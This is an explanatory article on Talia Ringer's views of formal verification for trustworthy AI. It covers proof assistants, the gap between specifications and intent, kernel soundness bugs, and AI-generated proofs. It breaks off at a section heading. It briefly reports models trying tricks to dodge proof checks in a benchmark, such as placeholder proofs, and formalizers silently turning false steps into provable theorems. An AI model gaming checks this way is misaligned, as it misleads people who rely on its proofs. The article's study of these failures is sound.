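# Talia Ringer on what formal verification can and cannot offer for trustworthy AI

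## What a machine-checked proof establishes, and Ringer's work on such proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a formal specification, a statement in a logical language of what the program must do. Talia Ringer (they/them), a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, builds tools that help people write such proofs and keep them working as the software changes. For decades formal verification was a specialist method, used in compilers, operating systems and flight control. Interest has widened because AI systems now write a great deal of code that nobody reads closely, and because some researchers hope that proofs could guarantee the behaviour of AI systems themselves. Ringer has commented on both uses of proof after years of work on proofs about ordinary programs.

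### From program to checked proof

In a podcast interview on 11 January 2021 (Building Better Systems, *Talia Ringer*), Ringer explained that an engineer writes a program, then a specification of what it means for the program to be correct, then a proof that the program meets the specification. The engineer does this in a proof assistant, software such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle in which people or programs write proofs and a small checker tests every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales points out that people could in theory do the checking by hand. There are far too many steps for that to be practical, so computers do it.

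A small theorem illustrates the steps. In a proof assistant, a list is either empty or one element in front of another list. The notation `x :: l` means the list with `x` in front of `l`, and `a ++ b` means two lists joined end to end. Two rules define a function `rev` that reverses a list. The reverse of the empty list is the empty list, and the reverse of `x :: l` is `rev l ++ [x]`, which is the reverse of `l` with `x` added at the end. The specification is that reversing any list twice gives back the original list.

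The proof goes by induction. One shows that the claim holds for the empty list, and then that if it holds for some list `l`, it also holds for `l` with one more element in front. Every list grows out of the empty list by finitely many such additions, so these two steps cover all lists. The empty case is immediate. For the other, assume that `rev (rev l) = l` and work out what happens to `x :: l`:

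`rev (rev (x :: l)) = rev (rev l ++ [x]) = x :: rev (rev l) = x :: l`

The first equality follows from the definition of `rev`, and the last from the assumption. The middle one needs a separate fact, that reversing a list with `x` at its end puts `x` at the front. Most people would accept this without proof on paper, but the checker requires one, so the engineer has to prove it by a second induction. If the list before `x` is empty, both sides are the list containing only `x`. If it begins with some `y`, reversal moves `y` to the end and leaves a shorter list to reverse. That list still ends in `x`, so the assumption of the second induction applies to it.

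Once the checker accepts all this, the theorem holds for lists of every length, including lists too long to fit in any computer's memory. The proof establishes only that theorem. A function that returned every list unchanged would satisfy the same specification. This is a small example of the specification gap, the difference between a formal specification and what people want.

A fuller example appears in *QED at Large*, a book-length survey by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020; journal issue dated 2019). Their program decides whether a string of letters matches a pattern such as `a*b`, meaning any number of a's followed by a b. They first write down rules for what counts as a match. They then give the program a type, a formal description of what it may return, which requires every answer to come with a proof that the string matches or a proof that it does not. They acknowledge that they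 may still have made mistakes, so they connect their work to an existing library of theorems about such patterns. An error in their rules would then go unnoticed only if it agreed with someone else's definitions. They also translate the program into the practical language OCaml and run it on strings for which they already know the answer. Much more of this effort goes into checking the specification than into the program.

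### The trusted base

The survey covers proof assistants that meet the de Bruijn criterion, which means that they produce a complete proof object that a small program, the kernel, can check. A bug in the tools used to find a proof can waste an engineer's time, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. A checked proof still depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. The main parts of the trusted base are the checker, the axioms, the model of the machine and the specification.

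Lean's checker failed publicly in July 2026, when it accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, published by Ramana Kumar. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the fault to a missing check in the kernel. The kernel did not inspect certain parameters in one kind of data-type definition, and a malformed term there led it to accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan, a postdoctoral researcher in Ringer's lab until 2025, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after that proof was reported. According to de Moura, the error was in the programming, and Lean's underlying logic was sound. A second checker, nanoda, which a different programmer had written in a different language, also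 accepted the false proof. The copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that newer copies did not have.

Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he notes that Isabelle and many other systems have had such bugs too. But de Moura reports that when an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity later found more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught every one. Nobody had relied on a false theorem in those cases, so Paulson's observation about the past still holds, but it looks too pessimistic as a forecast, at least for people who keep both checkers up to date.

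Lean's developers have since applied verification to the checker itself. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean came with four additional kernels by October 2026. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. It has a proof of consistency, which shows that anything it accepts has a model in set theory. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it does not protect against bugs in the compiler and runtime beneath con-leche. The developers added a version in a second programming language to guard against those bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls very few serious checker bugs over many years, then a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. He had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis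 appeared that November, people turned to con-leche to check it.

A proof assumes its axioms without proving them, so a false axiom can undermine everything that depends on it. In an early 2026 post, Ringer described finding a bug in a layer of about 40 axioms that one of their projects rested on. A kernel could not have caught the bug, because it takes axioms as given. Ringer then asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare the axioms with the document the project was formalizing, and the model found the same bug without a hint about where to look. Ringer called this promising but did not yet know whether the model's other comments meant anything.

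The model of the machine matters because a proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical description of a programming language or a processor. If the real chip behaves differently from that description, the device may fail even though the theorem is true. Engineers can shrink this part of the trusted base by verifying more layers. Ringer and colleagues describe a system in which one proves properties of a C program, then uses the correctness theorem of a verified compiler to carry them down to the machine code.

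A proof checker cannot establish that a specification says what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile, so the error would come to light, but Lean would accept a proof of a misstatement that happened to be true. Buzzard also cautions that somebody has to run the check. When Anthropic sent him 13 million lines of Lean containing a proof of the real theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

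### Why so few programs come with proofs

Testing `rev` on a million lists still leaves almost all possible lists untested. The best-known evidence that the difference between testing and proof matters in practice comes from compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. Ringer and colleagues recount how Csmith, a tool that generates test programs, found 79 bugs in the widely used compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The comparison is not controlled, since GCC and LLVM are much larger and do more, but it is still a very direct test of the method. The result is limited to the parts of CompCert that the proof covers.

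These proofs took a lot of work. CompCert's original development ran to about 35,000 lines, of which 13% was the compiler and 87% was specification and proof. The first correctness proofs for an operating system kernel took around 20 person-years, and by 2014 the kernel's specifications and proofs had reached 480,000 lines. Even for the toy theorem about lists, the proof was longer than the function.

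A proof also takes work to maintain after it is finished. Suppose someone redefines lists so that new elements join at the back. Reversing a list twice still gives the original list, but the proof above no longer works, because each of its steps relied on elements being added at the front. This happens all the time in real projects. In the Building Better Systems interview, Ringer mentioned an operating system with a security proof for one hardware architecture. Its users would love to have it on others, but each move requires changing the proofs. Ringer also described how an update to a proof assistant's standard library could break the developments of everyone who used it.

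### Ringer's research

Ringer went on to study this second burden, maintenance. They earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at the University of Maryland and worked for three years as a software engineer at Amazon before starting a doctorate at the University of Washington. They said in the same interview that research on proof assistants had mostly dealt with how to prove a system correct initially, whereas programs change constantly. Their 2021 thesis, *Proof Repair*, is about automatically updating a proof after the program, library or definition it depends on has changed.

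The technique works on the proof object, the complete record that the kernel checks. According to a talk abstract on the calendar of Illinois's Siebel School, a tool first compares versions by their meaning (semantic differencing), then transforms the old proof object to fit the change. Ringer's implementation, PUMPKIN PATCH, had by then helped simplify a verification of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection between a browser and a website.

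Proof repair has one large advantage over the automatic repair of ordinary programs, as Ringer explained to Joey Dodds, the host of Building Better Systems. Test suites are usually not enough to show that a patch to a program has worked, whereas a proof repair tool has a specification to aim at and a checker to test the result. Dodds objected that a change in the code sometimes makes the specification itself wrong. Ringer agreed, and said that a person could then approve or write the new specification, which would leave a human to decide what the program is for. Alternatively, the tool could make only well-defined changes that provably reflect the change elsewhere and nothing more.

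Ringer also wanted to know how proof engineers work. REPLICA, a 2020 study by Ringer, Alex Sanchez-Stern and two others, instrumented Coq to record, with permission, every change that about eight intermediate to expert users made over a month. The record was detailed enough to replay a whole development. Ringer says the raw data was nearly impossible to read, because a user who stepped back, edited a definition and stepped forward again left what looked like several changes but was really one. Eight volunteers are too few to represent all proof engineers, but the study gave tool builders real mistakes and fixes to work from.

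Ringer's goal in this work is a future in which verification is "accessible to all programmers, not just to experts", as they wrote in their biographical note for *Ask Me Anything on Mentoring with Talia Ringer*, a 2021 session at the programming-languages conference ICFP. They told Building Better Systems that they would like proofs to become as accessible as tests, which Amazon had expected its engineers to write for their own code. But they added that it "doesn't make sense to prove correct every single program you would ever write". They most wanted ordinary software engineers to be able to write and maintain proofs for critical programs.

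Ringer made that remark when a proof took months or years of expert labour, and proofs now take much less. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In a post of early 2026, Ringer wrote that the thesis work on proof repair had also become so commonplace that people who do proof repair no longer bother to cite it. More programs are probably worth proving now than in 2021, though Ringer's remark gives no figure for the threshold at that time.

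### Where Ringer's views on AI are recorded

Ringer's opinions about AI are scattered across different kinds of sources. The early interviews are mainly about proof engineering. The show notes for DevDiscuss' *How Will Proof Engineering Affect the Future of Software Development* (1 September 2021) link to papers on language models trained on code and on verified machine-learning software, so the connection with AI was probably already part of the conversation. An episode of The Thesis Review, a podcast about doctoral work, discusses *Proof Repair* and its relevance to machine learning.

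The longest source is The Gradient Podcast's *Talia Ringer*, a 106-minute interview released on 25 May 2023. According to its outline, Ringer turns to formal guarantees for machine-learning systems just before the one-hour mark, then to language models that produce proofs along with code, and, near the end, to "evil AI" and AI safety. In November 2025, *Nature* published Ringer's commentary on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system.

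Social media posts from 2025 and 2026 give some further evidence of Ringer's views, but the words in them are not always Ringer's own. In July 2025 Ringer (2025) reposted an invitation to see *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, a position paper with sixteen authors, including Ringer. The paper is good evidence that Ringer was willing to sign on to its position, but weaker evidence of how they would state it alone.

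## The gap between a formal specification and what people want

In 2021, Ringer told Building Better Systems that once a proof assistant has checked your proof, you know that your program "actually does what you said it does". This guarantee covers only what the specification states. People may write a specification that is incomplete or wrong, or ask for a program before they have decided what it should do, and a checker may still accept the proof.

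A formal specification can differ from what people want in three ways, which need different remedies. It can be too weak, accepting programs that its author would reject, or wrong, ruling out behaviour that the author wants. The third problem is that people may not have settled what they want, so even a carefully written specification has nothing definite to match.

### Sorting a list

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, so that [3,1,2] becomes [1,2,3]. An obvious specification is that the output must be in increasing order. For any two positions `i` and `j` in the output:

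`if i < j, then out[i] ≤ out[j]`

A function that turns [3,1,2], and every other list, into the empty list meets this specification. An output breaks the rule only if two of its numbers are in the wrong order, and the empty list has no numbers. The proof is very short, and a kernel would correctly accept it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same example. Its test data include 182 cases in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, where the specification does not match the English description of the program. All 182 pass verification. The original benchmark's builders designed the cases to pass, so the figure doesn't measure how common such errors are, but it shows that a verifier doesn't protect against them.

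One can repair the sorting specification by adding that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every number occurs equally often in both. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-part version as an example of a more formal specification. For [3,1,2], it rules out the empty list and every other output except [1,2,3]. The smallest number has to come first, the smallest of those remaining second, and so on, so every list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable output.

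The repaired specification still leaves a lot open. A function that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one would meet it. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings a second the search could take 77 years. An engineer who cares about running time has to specify that too, perhaps as a limit on the number of comparisons. The specification also doesn't settle whether anyone needed a sorted list. If the numbers are temperature readings and the next program depends on the order in which a sensor took them, sorting destroys information that somebody wanted, even if the sort has been proved correct.

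In the same example, if the author writes `<` where `≤` belongs, the input [2,2] has no acceptable output, because any rearrangement of it contains two equal numbers. No program can meet that specification, so the proof fails and the author will probably notice. If the author reverses the inequality instead, the specification requires decreasing order. A program can meet that, so the proof succeeds. This kind of mistake is more dangerous because no failed proof reveals it. Amster and colleagues give a similar case, in which the English describes a method that removes the first element of an array, but the formal version describes one that removes the last.

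### Mistakes by experts and by models

Experts miss gaps as simple as the one in the sorting example. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs and ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet the empty list always satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this by also requiring everything in both inputs to appear in the result. Automated checks on the same collection found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human labellers had missed.

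Models can also produce theorems that are true for the wrong reason. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. The benchmark's designers gave a deliberately false step to Kimina, a model for autoformalization, the machine translation of informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language. The step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's version made `x` a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. The designers found silent corrections like this in every fine-tuned formalizer they tested. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a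 company that sells verification, so they have a stake in the claim that specifications need expert care, but these figures come from other people's research and also support it.

A request can be ambiguous before anyone has made a mistake. Lahiri gives the example of "remove duplicates" applied to [1,2,3,2,4], which could mean keeping one copy of each number and returning [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once and returning [1,3,4]. A person who has one of these in mind can quickly say which, but this is harder for someone who has never thought about it. Brun and colleagues point out that users and developers often do not know precisely what they want. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks this problem grows as software gets closer to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple interface and well-defined duties,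 and a user interface to the seat, for which there is no formula.

### Ringer on specifications and axioms

Ringer's statements touch on the gap at several points but don't amount to a theory of it. In the 2021 interview, they allowed for a person to approve changed specifications. They also imagined a programmer telling a tool that an array has length five, and the tool replying that it could almost prove this but needed some help. This is the easier situation, because the programmer already knows what they mean and needs help with the proof.

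On their research page, Ringer asks how machine learning can help people "not just prove, but also specify what they want to prove". They present this as an open research question, which suggests they regard specification as a problem in its own right.

*QED at Large* gives a more systematic account, from the computer scientist Robert Pollack. As Ringer and colleagues summarise him, trust in a machine-checked proof involves a formal question, whether the proof follows the rules of the system, and an informal one, whether the theorem means what people take it to mean. A computer can settle the first. For the second, people rely partly on earlier mathematics that others have accepted. The survey also cites Freek Wiedijk, who showed that proof assistants could print formulas that they could not read back correctly, so even a careful reader may misjudge a theorem because of how the screen displays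 it.

In about March 2026, Ringer reported a bug in the axioms of a project that was probably part of Ringer's course on building a proof assistant. Both Ringer and Gemini 3 Pro had a source document to compare the axioms with, whereas a person who asks for new software often has none. One bug is little evidence, but it suggests that models can help check axioms when there is a trustworthy text to compare them with.

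In another post from the same month, Ringer reported from conversations with mathematicians that the definitions they want to use are often not the ones that autoformalization handles well, which typically come from mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Ringer saw this as a new use for proof repair, which could carry definitions, theorems and proofs from one version to the other. The idea is promising because both versions are formal, and one can prove that two formal definitions are equivalent but not that a formal definition matches an idea in a mathematician's head.

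The published outline of Ringer's 2023 interview with The Gradient Podcast lists a discussion of "Dual-use and 'correct behavior'" starting at one hour and twenty minutes, but it does not include what Ringer said.

### Properties that are easy to state

A defender of verification can reply that many valuable properties leave little room for misunderstanding. Almost nobody wants a program that crashes or reads memory it shouldn't. Brun and colleagues call such expectations implicit specifications, and they describe memory safety as semi-universal because most programs should have it, whatever their purpose. One can state these properties without interviewing users, so Anthropic made freedom from crashes one target when it verified open-source libraries.

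A short statement may also need an enormous proof. The conference organiser AI Engineer describes an example from its 2026 World's Fair in which the requirement was that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The proof ran to 32,000 lines. A person can judge the requirement in a few seconds and leave the kernel to check the proof. But a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged also meets the requirement, so anyone who wants smaller files still has to check the file sizes.

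The LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that proof limits where bugs can remain. If a program provably matches its specification, an attacker has to exploit either a difference between the specification and the world or a side channel that the formal model leaves out, such as the time a computation takes. The post therefore treats verification as one layer of defence among several. This seems right, and verification helps even where the specification gap is wide, because reviewers know where to look.

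For a property like memory safety, the formal specification nearly matches what people want, provided that the model of the machine is accurate. But proving memory safety leaves the rest of the program's behaviour uncertain, so a memory-safe banking program can still send money to the wrong account. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He also argues that readers could once assume that a verified system had a serious specification, because researchers staked their reputations on it and others reviewed and built on it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, and few of those specifications will get that kind of attention.

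### Tools for checking specifications

If people cannot review every specification unaided, software might help them. In mid-2025 Ringer reposted an announcement from the organisation Atlas Computing about an "IDE for validating specifications", an editor that uses Lean. The repost does not show that Ringer endorses the editor, and the question on the research page is better evidence of Ringer's interest.

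The simplest way to check a specification is to try it on examples before there is any program. Ringer and colleagues suggest this in *QED at Large* for their pattern-matching rules, where one can prove that "aaab" matches `a*b` and that "ab" does not match `b*`. Lahiri describes a way to automate the idea. For sorting, the method starts with a correct pair, input [3,1,2] and output [1,2,3], and confirms that the specification accepts it. It then changes the output to incorrect ones, such as [], [1,2] and [2,1,3], and counts how many the specification rejects. "The output is in increasing order" rejects only [2,1,3], which shows that the specification is too weak. Adding the condition that the output must be a rearrangement of the input makes it reject all three. The method depends on somebody supplying correct outputs and on the incorrect ones resembling mistakes that programs really make.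 It can do better than asking a model for its opinion. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a study in which running specifications caught errors that model judges had missed.

Amster and colleagues built claimcheck to compare a specification with the English request behind it. One model translates the formal text into plain English without seeing the request. A second model, which doesn't see the formal text, compares that translation with the request. They separated the two jobs because a model that already knows the request tends to read it into the formal text. They tested the tool on 3,234 examples in four formal languages and averaged the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of defective ones it rejected. This average was 88% to 93%, depending on the language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts.

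Most of that improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the defective statements, while a single model with the same list of harmless rewrites caught 95.9%. When the researchers also showed the judge the formal text, the advantage over that single model almost disappeared with the strongest judge they tried, so the two-step design may matter less as models improve. For now, such tools catch most weak and wrong specifications on these tests but miss too many to replace a careful reader where an error would be serious. They also assume the English request is correct, which it may not be.

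Readers also need specifications they can follow. *FlowCheck* (2026) has a deliberately limited language in which people without programming experience can state which actions and information flows they expect from a web application. Because of these limits, the language cannot express many properties. Good feedback is also hard to design. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where Alcino Cunha presented a large study of students learning to write specifications. Hints such as counterexamples did not improve what the students retained, and only precise error locations improved their immediate performance.

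When people haven't settled what they want, the most useful tool is probably one that asks them a good question. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-generated code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the effect is large. Each answer settles one ambiguity, but TiCoder finds only the ambiguities on which its candidate programs differ.

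Larger projects involve many such decisions, and they depend on one another. At the same seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen described an experiment in which people and AI agents worked on the design of search-and-rescue drones. The people kept reformulating the problem before they wrote anything formal, while the agents tended to commit to details too early. He concluded that agents could not yet reliably write specifications without human oversight. His results are preliminary and concern the systems of 2025. Newer agents may well be better at asking questions before they commit to details, but someone would still have to decide what the drones are for.

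## Proofs for code that AI writes

A language model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a proof assistant can then check the proof. If any step fails, the proof assistant's kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again. As long as the trusted base is sound, a model that uses a nonexistent lemma or omits a case wastes only computing time.

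Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues for these reasons that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. He would take AI-generated code with a proof over handcrafted code "any day". He also says it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, a claim that Lean's kernel bug of July 2026 showed to be a little too strong. A larger weakness in his argument is that the checker does not check whether the specification is right.

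### Certified and certifying systems

Ringer discussed this way of using models in a 2023 interview with The Gradient Podcast. The interview's outline has an entry, at one hour and five minutes, on certified and certifying systems and on getting language models to "spit out proofs along with code". A certified system has been proved correct once, for all its inputs. A certifying system instead gives a separate proof with each output, which the user can check.

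Compilers can work either way. CompCert is certified, because its correctness theorem covers every program that its verified parts compile. For the 2024 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP), Ringer co-authored a paper about compiling proofs along with programs, without proving the compiler correct.

A toy example shows why this can work. Suppose a program adds one to a counter, and a proof shows that the counter is never negative. The compiler translates both the program and the proof to the machine level, where the main step of the proof is that a register holding at least 0 still holds at least 0 after the addition (ignoring overflow). If a bug makes the compiler emit a subtraction instead, that step is false for a register holding 0, and the checker rejects the proof. If the bug makes the program add two, the program miscounts, but the counter still never goes negative, so a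 proof of the property the user asked for can still pass.

Language models suit the certifying approach because each program can come with its own proof, and nobody has to prove anything about the model itself. However, the model may fail to find a proof. A tool that proves 48% of a set of theorems has found no proof that the checker would accept for the other 52%, which is much less dangerous than being wrong about them.

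### Baldur and Cobblestone

Most learned proof tools before 2023 predicted one proof step at a time. They ran each step in the proof assistant, then searched for the next one based on what remained to be proved. *Baldur* (First, Ringer and two co-authors, 2023) took a simpler approach by fine-tuning Minerva, a language model trained on mathematics, to write a whole proof from the statement of the theorem. Baldur typically samples 16 or 64 proofs and checks them all in the proof assistant Isabelle. If they fail, a second model receives the theorem, a failed proof and Isabelle's error message, and writes a new proof.

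One of their examples concerns a function `f` with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The theorem is that applying `f` to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and then adding. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately. Baldur found a two-line proof using an induction rule that covers both. Another attempt started an induction without separating the two cases, and Isabelle returned an error because it could not determine which induction rule to use. The repair model learned from failures like this one, each paired with the correct human proof.

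Without repair, Baldur proved 47.9% of 6,336 Isabelle theorems, compared with 39.0% for earlier search-based methods. Repair added 1.5 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for the extra computation, and the error message was crucial to that gain. Thor, a tool that combines a learned model with search and conventional automation, proved 57.0% alone and 65.7% together with Baldur, so the two tools were evidently good at different theorems. These results are now dated, since they come from models of at most 62 billion parameters that could read about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

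When a tool writes a proof in one go, one bad step spoils the whole attempt. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which Ringer co-authored and which appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, presents a tool that keeps the parts that work. The tool first tries CoqHammer, a conventional automatic prover. If that fails, it prompts a language model for several complete proofs. Coq normally stops at the first error, so Cobblestone temporarily marks a broken part as admitted, carries on and records which later parts succeed. It then starts again on each part that is still unproved.

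For example, the tool had to prove that if node `i` is a neighbour of node `j` in a graph, then the graph has an entry for `j` that contains `i`. The prover CoqHammer failed on its own, and so did the model's proof. But the model's proof had split the problem into two smaller claims, that `j`'s entry is its set of neighbours and that `i` is in that set. CoqHammer proved the second immediately. The model's attempt at the first also failed, but it simplified the claim enough for CoqHammer to finish. The final proof combines pieces of the two failed proofs with two calls to CoqHammer.

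The researchers tested Cobblestone with GPT-4 on samples from open-source Coq projects:

| Tool | CoqGym sample | coq-wigderson sample |
|---|---|---|
| Proverbot9001, an earlier learned prover | 17% | 10% |
| Language model reasoning step by step | 25% | 19% |
| CoqHammer | 30% | 27% |
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% |
| Cobblestone, including runs with outside help | 58% | 55% |

The researchers chose coq-wigderson because it was newer than GPT-4's training data, so the model could not have memorised its proofs. CoqHammer, which does not memorise proofs, also did slightly worse on coq-wigderson, so the project is probably somewhat harder. Cobblestone's results fell further, perhaps partly because GPT-4 had already seen proofs from the other tests. A run cost $1.25 on average and took about 15 minutes.

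The last row allows for help from a person or another tool, either an outline of the proof or the relevant lemmas. This is close to what Ringer imagined in 2021, a tool that can almost prove something and prompts for the rest. One can't compare Cobblestone's percentages with Baldur's, because the proof assistants and theorems are different. In both cases, people had already stated and proved every theorem in the test, so the results measure how well a tool writes proofs, not whether anyone would have known what to prove.

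### Writing the program as well

The outline of the 2023 interview also has an entry on going from tests or formal properties to code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The name is a play on "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description, without a proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). The experiments used the 10,868 that passed quality checks.

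One task is to add two binary numbers, given as lists with the ones digit first. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. For [1,1] and [1], which stand for 3 and 1, both [0,0,1] and [0,0,1,0] meet the specification, because it allows extra zeros at the end.

A script first checks the model's answer for ways of dodging the proof, such as Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Some of the checks are based on tricks that models tried during the experiments. The verifier then runs, and if it reports errors, the model sees them and can try again, with five attempts on most tasks. The model may change the program between attempts to make the proof easier, even if that makes the program slower.

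Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference comes from the tools, since Dafny and Verus leave many steps to automatic solvers, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof. The tasks also differ. Of the 6,368 in Lean, 4,006 come from a collection with no counterpart in the other two languages, and some of those require several functions that work together. On the narrower task of verifying programs in Dafny, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

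Adding an English description of the task made no significant difference. This is reassuring about the models' grasp of formal language, but it also shows that a model can succeed without being told what the program is for.

Most of the benchmark's tasks involve a single function. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore pairs it with Dalek Bench, where a model must complete or repair proofs inside an existing Lean project. That is closer to the maintenance work Ringer studies.

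### Proofs about 123 libraries

These results were recent when *Nature* published Ringer's commentary on AlphaProof in November 2025. Less than a year later, models were proving properties of software that people already used. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published their proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The researchers began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many strange inputs and watch for failures. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them on open-source software, so every library in the study already had some. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, they converted the tests automatically into formal specifications. Claude then proved in Rocq that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program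 fail. A fuzzer may try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as the program exiting normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a line in the code saying that something must be true at that point, so the strength of the guarantee depends on what each test asserts. If a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the proof also covers that equality, but if a test only calls a function and discards the answer, the proof could hold even if the answer were always wrong.

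The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

The work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Proof attempts expose such bugs because a proof that a write stays inside a buffer must cover every case. If the prover can't complete the proof, either the argument needs more work or some input breaks the program.

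In a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, meets RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. Meeting that standard is a much stronger property than not crashing. The proof was possible because somebody had already written down in detail what the program should do.

The guarantees for the 123 libraries cover only the 239 entry points that the tests call, only inputs within the size limit, and only a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, an open processor design. The last restriction matters in practice because most servers and laptops use x86 or Arm processors, which run different machine code. A proof for RISC-V is good evidence that the source code has no ordinary memory bug, but it is not a proof about the x86 version.

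Others are working on proofs for compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of an x86 Linux program, including its built-in standard C library. Leip says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, and that the project combines frontier AI models with expert guidance. Google DeepMind also has a system for compiled code, AlphaProof Code. *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (TWiT, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Steve Gibson called cryptographic software a natural use for it.

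### What a cheap proof establishes

Nobody is going to read 600,000 lines of proof about one binary, but readers need only the theorem and the trusted base to know what the proof establishes. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining faults will be in those two places. Keles observes that people used to ask how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove about it.

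*log who watches the watchers* gives an example of a fault in the trusted base. Its author ran a fuzzer on a version of zlib with a correctness proof, and the fuzzer exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The theorems about zlib could still be true, because the proof assumed that the runtime was correct. Proofs about compiled code avoid some of this risk. They apply to the instructions that the processor executes, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct, but they still depend on the model of the processor and the operating system.

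Proofs that are easy to produce also help people who never rely on the finished theorem. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software packages, mostly in Lean, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run answers the question "is this code correct?". They are right to separate finding bugs from establishing correctness. A developer can reproduce and fix a bug even if the specification that led to it was poor. But if the model finds no more bugs, the developer has to ask whether its Lean version matches the code that runs and whether it proved anything worth having.

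### When the model writes the specification

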